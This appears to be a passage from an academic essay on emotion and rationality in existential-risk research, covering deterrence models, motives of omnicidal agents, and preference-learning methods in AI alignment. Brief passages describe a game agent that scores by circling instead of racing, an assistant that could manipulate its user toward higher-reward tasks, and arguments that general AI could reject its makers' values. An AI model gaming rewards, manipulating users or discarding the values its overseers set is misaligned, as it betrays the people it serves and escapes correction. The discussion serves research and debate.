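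The answers in Schubert's study do better. People who read that humanity would have a wonderful future were much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad than people who read the basic version. How good the future will be is relevant on most views, though someone indifferent to future people could reasonably ignore it. The reminder is a less certain case because, although it drew attention to something true and relevant, it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

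Applying the test requires already knowing which features are relevant, and people disagree about that. A strict utilitarian might say that whether the villagers consented makes no difference if the number of deaths is the same. On that view, their indignation is a response to the lack of consent, but the lack of consent isn't a reason for it. The test can expose feelings that depend on photographs or percentages, which nobody would defend, but it can't settle a dispute between moral theories. It can also show that a feeling consistently depends on a feature that a theory leaves out, and the theory's defenders then have to explain why so many people are wrong to care about that feature.

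The same test applies to people who claim not to rely on emotion. An analyst may be untroubled by a plan to cool the atmosphere by setting off volcanoes. If the same plan would deeply trouble her when the volcano was near her own house, her calm depends partly on where she lives.

### Value, probability and motive

All these cases concern what is bad about a disaster. Emotion is much weaker evidence of how likely one is. Yudkowsky cites surveys in which people thought that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about sixteen times as many. They also thought that murder kills more people than diabetes. Their errors closely matched how much space newspapers gave to each cause of death. People also underestimate dangers that nobody has experienced, such as human extinction. Those who live on flood plains, for example, tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst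 that can happen.

Feelings about benefits also affect judgements about danger. In one set of experiments, people who learned that a technology was more useful than they had thought also came to see it as safer, although they had learned nothing about its safety. Yudkowsky noticed this in himself. He once expected more good from artificial intelligence than from any other technology, and felt no anxiety about it. After further study he still expected as much good from it, but it worried him more than any other technology. Davies and Roy-Stang have since examined how such biases could distort the public's view of artificial intelligence.

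An experienced nurse's unease about a patient may be good evidence that something is wrong, because she has seen thousands of patients and learned what happened to them. Nobody has had that kind of practice with existential catastrophes. A researcher's dread of an engineered pandemic can remind her how much there is to lose, but she has to study laboratories and viruses to find out how likely such a pandemic is.

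Emotion can also move people to act whether or not it is good evidence of anything. The philosopher Phil Torres used this distinction in a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker complained about a "drumbeat of doom" that might drive people to despair. He cited a survey in four English-speaking countries, where most respondents who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. He added that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

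Torres agreed that emotions have no bearing on whether a claim about risk is true, but argued that they matter most when the claim is true. If a danger is real, somebody has to persuade people to vote, give money or change careers because of it, and that person needs to know whether a warning is likely to move them to act or make them give up. As a personal example, Torres said that fear about the future had been the main motive for taking up the subject.

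Torres is right about the distinction, and it applies in both directions. A terrifying film that persuades a million people to campaign against nuclear weapons doesn't make nuclear war any more likely. The misery a warning causes isn't evidence against it either. Pinker could still be right that some warnings do harm, but his survey doesn't show it, because people who were already inclined to look after themselves may have been more willing to believe that everything was about to collapse.

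One personal example can't show that fear generally makes people useful. Roeser thinks people need to be aware of the danger of nuclear war to do anything about it, but also need to ignore it, because otherwise the rest of what they do could seem pointless. Fear may not lead to action even when the danger is in the same room. In a well-known experiment, smoke began to enter a room where people were waiting. When they were alone, 75 per cent of them went to report it. When each sat with two of the experimenters' assistants, who ignored the smoke, they kept glancing at the assistants' calm faces and only 10 per cent reported it.

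## Irrational motives in accounts of how catastrophe happens

Critics accuse existential-risk researchers of expecting generals, terrorists and voters to choose sensibly.

Torres, a writer within the field, made a related complaint in 2016. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres 2016) says that Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper classifies risks in several ways but makes "only the vaguest references" to types of malicious agent. That December, Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* still found "surprisingly little discussion" of the question in its title. The complaint is fair to the 2002 paper. Bostrom explains how tiny self-replicating machines could eat the biosphere or block out the sun, but says of the person who might release them only that he has "malicious intent". This gap in the account is not a prediction that people will be rational.

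### Who would press the button

Torres (2016) tried to fill the gap in *Agential Risks*. Torres compared a world full of doomsday weapons, whose inhabitants are hardly ever violent, with a world that has only one such weapon but whose inhabitants love war. Anyone who counted only the weapons would think the peaceful world was in more danger. Torres concluded that researchers should study agents as carefully as they study tools.

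Torres also distinguishes error from terror. A technician who lets a virus escape and a terrorist who releases it may kill the same number of people, but only the terrorist means to. Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential catastrophe by mistake than would choose to cause one. Even closely regulated laboratories have accidents. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control once contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with a strain of bird flu that had killed 386 people. A deliberate attack can also cause a catastrophe by mistake, for example if a government fires enough missiles to win a war and brings on a nuclear winter.

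To find out who might cause a catastrophe on purpose, Torres imagines that everyone on Earth has a doomsday button, and describes five kinds of agent who might press it:

- *Superintelligence.* A machine far more intelligent than people might destroy them out of hostility, or because they were in the way of some other goal.
- *Idiosyncratic actors.* These people have private grievances. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, spent years in a zoning dispute with his town. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer, knocked down one building after another and shot himself. He believed that God had asked him to do it.
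- *Ecoterrorists.* Some might want to save other species from humanity. Others, like Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, want to end industrial civilisation.
- *Religious terrorists.* The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to start a final world war.
- *Rogue states.* A government could take over the world and rule it so badly that humanity never recovered.

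Anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everybody else dead and be willing to die too. Most violent groups don't meet this condition, because they want their own side to survive. Suicide bombers usually die for a group that will outlive them. Aum Shinrikyo expected a war that its members would survive, and members of Heaven's Gate killed only themselves. Torres found no notable group that wanted both to kill everyone and to die.

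The evidence about individuals is weaker. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button. But nobody can know this, and hating a school is very different from hating everyone alive. Torres replies that if one person could destroy the world, unusual cases are the ones to study.

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated what such agents want to do from why they want to do it. The possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start a worldwide or apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. People can share an aim for very different reasons. For example, one person might want humanity to die out because he cares about whales, and another because he resents being ridiculed by his neighbours.

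### Deterrence on paper

Governments usually try to deter deliberate attacks by threatening punishment, which works only on agents who would mind being punished. The table gives invented payoffs for two nuclear powers, A and B, where A is deciding whether to attack B. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B would retaliate | B would not retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −100, −100 | 10, −60 |
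| A holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If A's leaders think there is a probability q that B would retaliate, the expected payoff from attacking is

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q.

This is above zero only if q is less than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. So a threat can keep the peace even if A's leaders think B is probably bluffing.

Once A has attacked, however, B gets −60 by doing nothing and −100 by retaliating, because A would strike again. If B's leaders care only about these payoffs, they won't retaliate, and A's leaders can work that out before they attack. The economist Thomas Schelling concluded from problems of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that it can be a disadvantage to be known as rational. If A's leaders believe that B's president would retaliate in a fury, they will hold back.

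Real fury would deter as well as pretended fury. If revenge is worth 50 to the president, retaliating gives her −50, which is better than the −60 she gets from not retaliating. Rose McDermott and colleagues argued in 2017 that the human desire for revenge is a large part of what makes nuclear threats believable. Sabine Roeser hopes that compassion would stop leaders from striking back, but nuclear threats would deter nobody if everyone expected compassion to have that effect.

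Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. Suppose A demands an island that is worth 5 to B. B won't start a war that costs 100 to keep it, but may put its forces on an alert that has a 2 per cent chance of causing one by accident, since the expected cost is only 2. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared this to one of two climbers, roped together, moving closer to the edge of a cliff to frighten the other. If countries run a 2 per cent risk in each of ten crises, the chance of at least one war is

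1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

Bostrom observes in his 2002 paper that making one's own weapons or control systems risky can sometimes be an advantage. So a researcher who assumes that everyone is rational can still predict a catastrophe that nobody wants.

Seeming mad is difficult to do well, because an opponent has to believe that a leader is mad enough to start a nuclear war but sane enough to call it off if the opponent gives in. Richard Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman recalled that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert so that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to compromise, but the concessions he wanted didn't follow.

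### Why threats fail

Leaders can misjudge the probability of retaliation. If A's leaders think it is 5 per cent when it is really 90, they will conclude that they should attack, even though their arithmetic is correct. The political scientist Robert Jervis collected many such errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders who know that they are arming only for defence tend to assume that their rivals know it too. When the rivals arm in response, the leaders see this as aggression and buy more weapons. E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* warns that this process could lead two states into a nuclear confrontation that neither intended.

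In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that wishful thinking causes some of these errors. Lebow's example was the Falklands War. Argentina's military rulers faced unrest at home in 1982 and badly needed a success, so they persuaded themselves that Britain would not fight for the islands. British ministers were just as confident that Argentina would not invade. More careful intelligence work might not have helped, because leaders who need to believe something can find a reason to dismiss the evidence against it.

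Stein's work on Egypt suggests that threats can fail even when leaders judge their opponent fairly well. President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was stronger when he attacked it in 1973, but he found the loss of the Sinai peninsula intolerable. In the table, A gets 0 by holding back. If holding back costs A 20 instead, attacking is better whenever

10 − 110q > −20,

which means any q below about 27 per cent. And if a ruler expects to lose power and be killed unless he attacks, so that holding back also costs him 100, he will attack unless retaliation is certain.

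Two other political scientists, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, objected in 1989 that case studies of failed deterrence give a misleading picture, because when a threat works so well that nobody considers attacking, there is no crisis for a historian to study. Jervis, Lebow and Stein can show that leaders have ignored threats for psychological reasons, but not how often this happens. But even rare failures matter if one could destroy civilisation.

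Honour can also change what leaders think is worth risking. In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), Lebow judged that a wish for standing helped to cause 62 of 94 wars since 1648, and a wish for security 19. These figures depend on his reading of the leaders' motives, and a country may want standing because it brings security. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a clearer case. Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba. Castro later said he had expected Cuba to be destroyed.

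Offering people money to compromise can backfire. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about possible peace deals that required giving up things such as land or the right of refugees to return. Among those who treated the issue as sacred, adding money to the deal increased anger and support for violence, contrary to the assumption that extra money can only improve an offer. Their opposition softened if the other side made a painful symbolic concession of its own.

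If an attacker welcomes destruction and values mutual destruction at +100 instead of −100, every increase in the chance of retaliation makes attacking more attractive rather than less.

### A small chance and many people

People who want mass destruction are rare, but that would protect us less if technology made it easy to cause. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Cities would be destroyed by "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists", and by people who just wanted to see what would happen. He lists diverse motives among the features that make the present world vulnerable, and uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. In the interview *How civilization could destroy itself*, he adds that any population of a million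 will include some people who would use such power. This is direct evidence that he doesn't expect everyone to be rational.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why a few people matter so much. Suppose N people are capable of mass destruction, and each has a chance p of attempting it in any year. The chance that one person makes no attempt in one year is 1 − p. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in T years is

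1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Suppose each capable person has a one in ten million chance of making an attempt in any given year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.5 per cent with 1,000 capable people and about 39 per cent with 100,000, even though each person's chance is the same in both cases.

A threat of punishment can lower p, but only by deterring people who would mind being punished. The table compares such threats with other measures.

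| Measure | N | p | T | Chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 10^-7 | 50 years | 39% |
| Threats remove four fifths of the yearly chance | 100,000 | 2 × 10^-8 | 50 years | 10% |
| Threats remove one fifth of it | 100,000 | 8 × 10^-8 | 50 years | 33% |
| Licensing leaves a tenth as many capable people | 10,000 | 10^-7 | 50 years | 5% |
| Inventors make the weapon harmless after ten years | 100,000 | 10^-7 | 10 years | 10% |

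Governments can reduce N indirectly by threatening suppliers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers wouldn't need their own machines. A fine won't scare a man who wants to die with everybody else, but it will scare a company that could sell him dangerous DNA. A policy can therefore rely on the company's self-interest without assuming anything about the man's.

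*The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that once dangerous technology is widespread, only the number of people who have it will matter, not their exact motives. The model doesn't support this, because when the overall chance of an attempt is small, halving each person's chance of making one reduces it about as much as halving the number of people. Motives also matter when power is concentrated. If each of the nine nuclear states had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, the chance of at least one such war in 50 years would be about 36 per cent, nearly as high as for the 100,000 people.

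The model leaves out the possibility that most attempts might fail. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the 39 per cent would become about a 0.5 per cent chance of a successful attack. The model also leaves out imitation. The Columbine killers wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing four years earlier, so one attempt may make others more likely. The formula would still give the chance of a first attack, but more attacks might follow than it implies.

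### Malevolence and fanaticism

David Althaus, who writes about long-term risks, worries more about rulers than about lone killers. In 2020 he and Tobias Baumann pointed to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as evidence that people with malevolent personalities can gain enormous power, and proposed research into hard-to-cheat tests for such traits. Those dictators didn't want humanity to die out, so they would not have pressed Torres's button. A similar ruler could still make the future terrible if technology allowed him or his successors to rule for ever.

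Althaus discusses the dangers of malevolence and ideological fanaticism in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. Malevolence includes psychopathy, sadism, narcissism, spite, and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs, treat doubters as evil, demonise outsiders, and often justify violence by promising a perfect future.

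Althaus thinks fanaticism and sadism both threaten Toby Ord's Long Reflection, which relies on people changing their minds. Many fanatics forbid doubt, and some sadists regard empathy as a weakness. Althaus acknowledges that other people with malevolent traits would get rid of those traits if they could. He also thinks it is harder to bargain with someone who values suffering than with someone who is selfish. A selfish ruler might agree to close his prison camps in exchange for something else he wants, because the camps are only a means to him, but a ruler who thinks his prisoners deserve to suffer would be giving up something he values for its own sake.

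Althaus calls such dangers "inner existential risks" because they come from people's values and beliefs. It seems to him that most discussion in the field is about outer risks, such as asteroids, pathogens and machines. That supports a milder form of the criticism, that researchers have paid too little attention to motives. But he and Torres are part of the field, and neither assumes that people are reasonable.

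### Hateful ends and irrational means

Many of the people these writers describe are rational agents in the technical sense. A man who hates humanity and spends twenty years learning virology may not violate any rule of decision theory. Aum Shinrikyo held bizarre beliefs about the end of the world, but its members prepared methodically, recruiting trained scientists and building their own laboratories.

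The virologist differs from a general who wants above all to protect his city but launches his missiles in a rage, although he knows the reply will destroy it. Almost anybody would share the general's aim, but his action defeats it. A government could guard against the general by requiring a second officer's consent or an hour's delay, in which he may calm down. An hour's delay would make no difference to the virologist, so the government would have to keep him out of the laboratory.

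An analyst who assumed that everyone maximises expected utility could predict the virologist's behaviour quite well if she knew what he wanted, but she would be wrong about the general even if she knew exactly what he wanted. The criticism that researchers expect people to behave rationally is therefore strongest when they discuss panic, rage and wishful thinking in governments, and weaker when they discuss terrorists.

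In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considers a less hateful case, in which humanity one day decides that it is better not to exist and stops having children. He thinks this very unlikely, and says it would be no disaster if those people were right. If they were wrong, humanity would die out because of a mistake about value, even though nobody was angry, cruel or confused about how to get what they wanted.

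### Humiliation, love and meaning

Psychopathy and sadism explain only some violence, and researchers who look only for these will miss people with more familiar motives. Motives can be hard to identify, as in the Columbine massacre. Torres attributes it mainly to revenge for bullying. The journalist Dave Cullen, in *Columbine* (2009), described one killer as a psychopath and the other as suicidally depressed, and thought bullying was a poor explanation.

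Torres does discuss humiliation, and describes both Columbine and Heemeyer's attack as responses to perceived bullying. Torres also cites the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who says people are more likely to see a struggle as a cosmic war when it threatens their identity and dignity, they can't bear the thought of losing, and they see no ordinary way to win. Religious stories about the end of the world then help them make sense of their suffering and give them hope. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski similarly argues that many terrorists are looking for significance, often after a humiliation. Such accounts explain why violence attracted a particular person better than they predict who will turn to it, since most humiliated people never hurt anybody.

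Torres uses these ideas to predict that climate change will produce more apocalyptic movements. In the main example, Torres links climate change to a severe drought in Syria, and the drought to civil war and then the growth of the Islamic State. In 2017, Jan Selby and his colleagues disputed the links between climate change, the drought and the war, so the example is weaker than Torres suggests.

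Love plays a smaller part, mostly as a limit on violence. In Torres's account, people who want their own group to survive have a reason not to destroy the world. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, called himself "inordinately loving" and said he was defending his country. Torres counts him among those who might cause a global disaster but would not want human extinction. An ecoterrorist who loves other species but not his own has no such reason to hold back.

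Ordinary attachments could also contribute to a catastrophe that nobody wants. An engineer who suspects that her project is dangerous may stay because she is loyal to her colleagues, takes pride in the work, and has children to feed. Torres's discussion of error is mainly about how many people will have access to dangerous tools, and hardly mentions such reasons for taking risks. Torres later recommended combining the study of dangerous agents with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom". Kemp argues that a small number of powerful states and companies, most of them pursuing power or profit, would be most responsible for a global catastrophe.

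In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) traces existential-risk research to rationalist and positivist traditions and finds that it has engaged relatively little with sociology and social theory. Sociologists and social theorists have studied loyalty, status and belonging for more than a century.

Noah Taylor, a peace researcher at the University of Innsbruck, wants to combine existential-risk research with peace and conflict studies. In a talk to effective altruists, Taylor proposed joint research on wars between great powers, pandemics, climate change and new technologies. *Existential Risks in Peace and Conflict Studies* (Taylor, 2023) adds totalitarianism to these topics. The book's chapter summaries don't mention emotion or meaning in life, although one chapter is about why human extinction would be bad and what peace is for.

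Taylor says more about emotion in the talk. He thinks much the same emotions drive conflicts in families and between countries, and that people who mistrust each other often feel that they are excluded or don't belong. He examines conflicts through four ideas of peace: security, justice, harmony, and the acceptance that people hold different truths. Someone who thinks only about security may send in soldiers and fail to notice that neighbours have stopped speaking to each other. Taylor says much less about what makes life meaningful, and he acknowledges that researchers find it hard to measure whether peace work succeeds over several decades.

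When an audience member asked how to keep malevolent people out of power, Taylor questioned the idea of a "spoiler", negotiators' term for someone who wrecks a peace process. He said such people have often been left out of the talks or have needs that nobody has addressed. But he also described people who join a peace process to do harm because they make money selling weapons or drugs while the fighting continues. These people understand their own interests, and a better hearing would only help them protect their trade.

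## Rational-choice models of people in AI alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment try to get AI systems to act in accordance with human values, so they have to infer what people want from their behaviour. Many of them start from a formula that represents a person as someone who aims for the most valuable option but sometimes makes mistakes. Alignment is the only branch of existential-risk research that literally models people as maximisers, though imperfect ones.

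Researchers want to learn people's values because goals that engineers write by hand often go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a computer game but never finished the course, because it scored highly by driving in circles and crashing. The alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from what people do. The function gives each action in each situation a number according to how much the person values it.

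### The Boltzmann model

To get from actions to values, the machine needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in physics. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to

exp(β × the option's value),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the outcome is uncertain, the value is an expected value. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

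Suppose tea is worth 1 to a woman and coffee is worth 0. If β is 1, the chance that she chooses tea is

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 73 per cent,

which leaves 27 per cent for coffee. If β is 0, both exponentials equal 1 and she chooses each drink half the time, whatever it is worth to her. If β is 5, she chooses tea more than 99 per cent of the time.

A machine can use this model in reverse to infer her preferences from her choices. Suppose it is told that β is 1 and that she values one drink at 1 and the other at 0, but not which is which, so it starts with even odds. Each time she chooses tea, the odds that she prefers tea rise by a factor of 2.718. After she has chosen tea three times, the probability that she prefers it is about 95 per cent.

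This works well if her mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out, but it works badly for a man who wants to give up smoking and still lights a cigarette every morning. After ten mornings, the same calculation gives odds of about 22,000 to one that he would rather smoke. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways, which random noise can't represent. They also point out that many decisions are too complicated for anyone to solve exactly.

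### From human comparisons to language models

Developers of language models have used the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two answers to a question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. It treats the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B as

exp(r of A) / (exp(r of A) + exp(r of B)),

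which is the Boltzmann model with β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores until they make the choices people actually made as likely as possible. If 73 per cent of the comparisons favour A, the gap between the scores should settle near 1. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A later method, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model but keeps the formula.

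The 73 per cent might come from people who all slightly prefer A and sometimes choose the other answer by mistake. It might also come from a firm majority for A and a firm minority who noticed that A contains an insult. The formula gives the same scores in both cases, so it treats the minority's objection as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of the people comparing answers don't notice some form of discrimination, a system trained on their choices will very probably do harm.

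### Values and mistakes look alike

An observer can't tell from smoking alone whether a smoker likes cigarettes or is failing to resist them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, in general, behavior alone doesn't reveal whether people are acting on their preferences or failing to. They worked on this at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the field's own researchers raised this difficulty.

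Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, paired with a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, laziness and bias. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R). They generously assume that it can predict perfectly what she would do in every situation. Even so, it can't work out R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

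Take a woman who puts up an umbrella whenever it rains. All of these descriptions fit:

- She wants to stay dry, and she chooses well.
- She wants to get wet, and she always does whatever is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing, and puts up umbrellas by reflex.
- She wants only to perform exactly the movements she performs, and succeeds every time.

The second description is the mirror image of the first. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as if it were its negative. Then

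(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act alike. Asking the woman what she wants doesn't settle it, because answering is something she does too. If she always defeats her own purposes, she'll say that she likes being dry.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest description doesn't help, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. A description and its mirror image are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. The reflex description is simpler still, since it contains little besides the behaviour. A realistic account of a person has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger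 for chocolate than for wine. The true description is therefore probably longer than several silly ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this last step and don't prove it.

They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it can't get these from observation. The Boltzmann model already makes one by requiring β to be positive. With β at −1, tea worth 0 and coffee worth 1, the woman would again choose tea 73 per cent of the time. Researchers rule this out by assuming, surely correctly, that people tend to choose what they value.

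The result doesn't mean that machines will infer that everyone wants the opposite of what they choose. The difficult cases are ones like the smoker's, where sensible people disagree about whether his habit or his resolution shows what he really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a study of the Allais gambles in which people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine can't separate values from errors without some assumption about such questions.

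Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming what psychologists call resource rationality, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving time and thought. A man who drives to his old office on his first day in a new job has followed a habit that usually spares him from planning. A machine that makes this assumption would give more weight to what people choose after long deliberation, and could recognise a failed plan as a failure. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases made sense in the conditions people evolved in. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it wrongly equates people's goals with what evolution selected for. Resource rationality is a better assumption than treating mistakes as random noise, but it still presupposes what reasonable people are like.

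### What mistakes can reveal

A person's mistakes can help a machine infer their values if the machine knows which mistakes they make. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known values and biases, and measured how well a machine recovered the values from their behaviour. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's values well enough to check the machine's answer.

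"Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference" starts with the standard equation for perfect planning, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and alters one part at a time. Discounting the future more heavily gives a short-sighted person, and inflating the chance of good outcomes gives an optimist. In 20 small random environments, a machine watched up to 30 of a simulated person's actions and had to infer which of 64 possible sets of values the person held. With enough data, the machine learned more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one at some strength of every kind of irrationality except a form of loss aversion.

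If the tea drinker were perfectly rational, she would always choose tea, whether it was worth 1 to her or 3. With β at 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 and 95 per cent if it is worth 3, so an observer can estimate how strongly she prefers tea from how often she chooses it.

Chan and colleagues found something similar in a driving simulation in which a machine inferred a driver's values from how she drove. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead did the same unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she left the road to overtake. There were four possible sets of values, and the machine gave the right one a geometric mean probability over trials of about 50 per cent for the three-step driver, 44 per cent for the five-step driver and 25 per cent,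 no better than guessing, for the seven-step driver.

A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour needs a roughly accurate model of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues found that when the machine assumed Boltzmann noise but people had other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one. A machine that assumes she saw both will infer that the larger one is hardly worth more to her. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise.

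The simulated people in Chan and colleagues' study had one bias each, whereas real people have many, some of which psychologists have yet to discover. The study also told the machine what each person's bias was, which Armstrong and Mindermann had shown it can't work out from behavior alone. Still, anyone who wants machines to learn human values has a practical reason to stop assuming that people are rational. Some alignment researchers are trying to measure how useful irrationality is for this purpose, so it is odd to accuse the field of ignoring it.

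### Preferences or standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for alignment, so better models of human error would not answer their objection. They oppose what they call the "preferentist" approach, which holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a rational agent should maximise expected utility. Under this approach, an aligned AI system has to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many people.

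Critics of these models mainly object that preferences come from reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. Elizabeth Anderson made a similar point about love, but for a machine the omission is also a practical problem. If a man always takes the train instead of flying, he may be afraid of heights, worried about the climate or fond of the view. A machine that has only his ranking of trains and planes can't work out whether to book him a new option, such as an airship.

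The usual reward function can miss motives that depend on the past, because it adds up a reward for each moment based on the situation at that moment. If a man returns a book on Friday because he promised to on Monday, a description of Friday may not include the promise. Engineers can add it, but only if they think of it. A single number also can't represent incomplete preferences, such as those of the woman torn between the village school and the research ship.

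Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as whether they are kind, beautiful or honest. She then weighs the results against each other as far as she can, though some options may remain incomparable, and finally she decides. This model is closer to how people describe their own choices, but a machine using it would have to learn much more from the same behaviour.

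People's preferences also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct them partly through interaction with AI systems. If alignment only means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects its users is no better aligned than one that teaches its users to want what it supplies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how an assistant that maximizes its total reward across all tasks could end up manipulating its user in this way. If it receives a reward of 0.9 for a poem and 0.5 for a tax return, it has an incentive to persuade its user not to do her taxes.

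Their alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, so it would admit when it didn't know what someone wanted and wouldn't claim that one of two incomparable careers was better. It might also refuse to help an angry man hurt somebody, however strong his preference. Systems with other roles would have other standards, so alignment wouldn't require adding up everyone's preferences.

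The proposal moves some of the difficulty to agreeing on standards and learning them. People disagree about what makes a good assistant, and the powerful may do most of the negotiating. A machine also has to learn the agreed standards from somebody's judgements, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem applies to standards as much as to preferences. If reviewers keep choosing the longer answer as more helpful, either they think length is helpful or they are mistaking it for helpfulness, and their choices alone don't show which.

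Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are fairly mild in their criticism of existing methods. They accept that reward functions are adequate for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also observe that people who compare a language model's answers are usually judging which is more truthful or less harmful, as the developers asked them to, rather than reporting what they want from life. On this reading, the formula assumes only that a reviewer is more likely to pick the more truthful answer when the difference is large, which is a much weaker claim than a theory of human nature.

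### Written principles

Some developers also state the standards in words. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcomed this as a step towards their proposal because it makes clear that the target is a standard of conduct. Writing the standards down can also move moral decisions from whoever compares the answers to a document that outsiders can read and criticise.

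Methods based on principles can still use the Boltzmann model. In the second stage of the original method, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and developers train a reward model on these choices with the same formula they used for human choices. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and this requires no model of people.

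Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight any company now gives to principles, comparisons and tests. *Constructive Alignment* finds that much of the literature on AI safety still treats preferences as a target to infer and then optimise. Critics can therefore fairly say that the rational-choice model remains influential, but researchers can use it without believing that people are rational calculators.

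### A machine free to reject its values

All these methods assume that a machine will keep the values it learns. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen dispute this in *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast interview with Reid Blackman. They argue that it is impossible to align an artificial general intelligence, a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. In their view, building one also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values its makers chose.

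Schuster and Woods worried about what a superintelligence would do to the human condition, whereas this argument applies existentialist ideas to the machine itself. People can question the values their parents taught them, and sometimes reject them. A machine that could never do this would lack a human ability, so its intelligence would not be fully general.

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar but weaker conclusion. It argues that general intelligence requires autonomy and lifelong learning, which inevitably bring the capacity for dangerous behaviour. It concludes that nobody should expect perfect alignment. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) likewise argues that machines capable of moral agency would not necessarily share human values, especially if they were autonomous.

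The best reply is that being able to reject a value isn't a reason to reject it. A mother can consider whether to stop loving her son without being at all likely to stop. When she examines one of her values, she relies on her other values. A machine would have to do the same, so its makers could try to give it values that it would still endorse after thinking them over. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith argues that this kind of reflection matters because AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. He expects advanced systems to be able to do philosophy by default, and thinks the main challenge is to make them disposed to do it in ways people would endorse.

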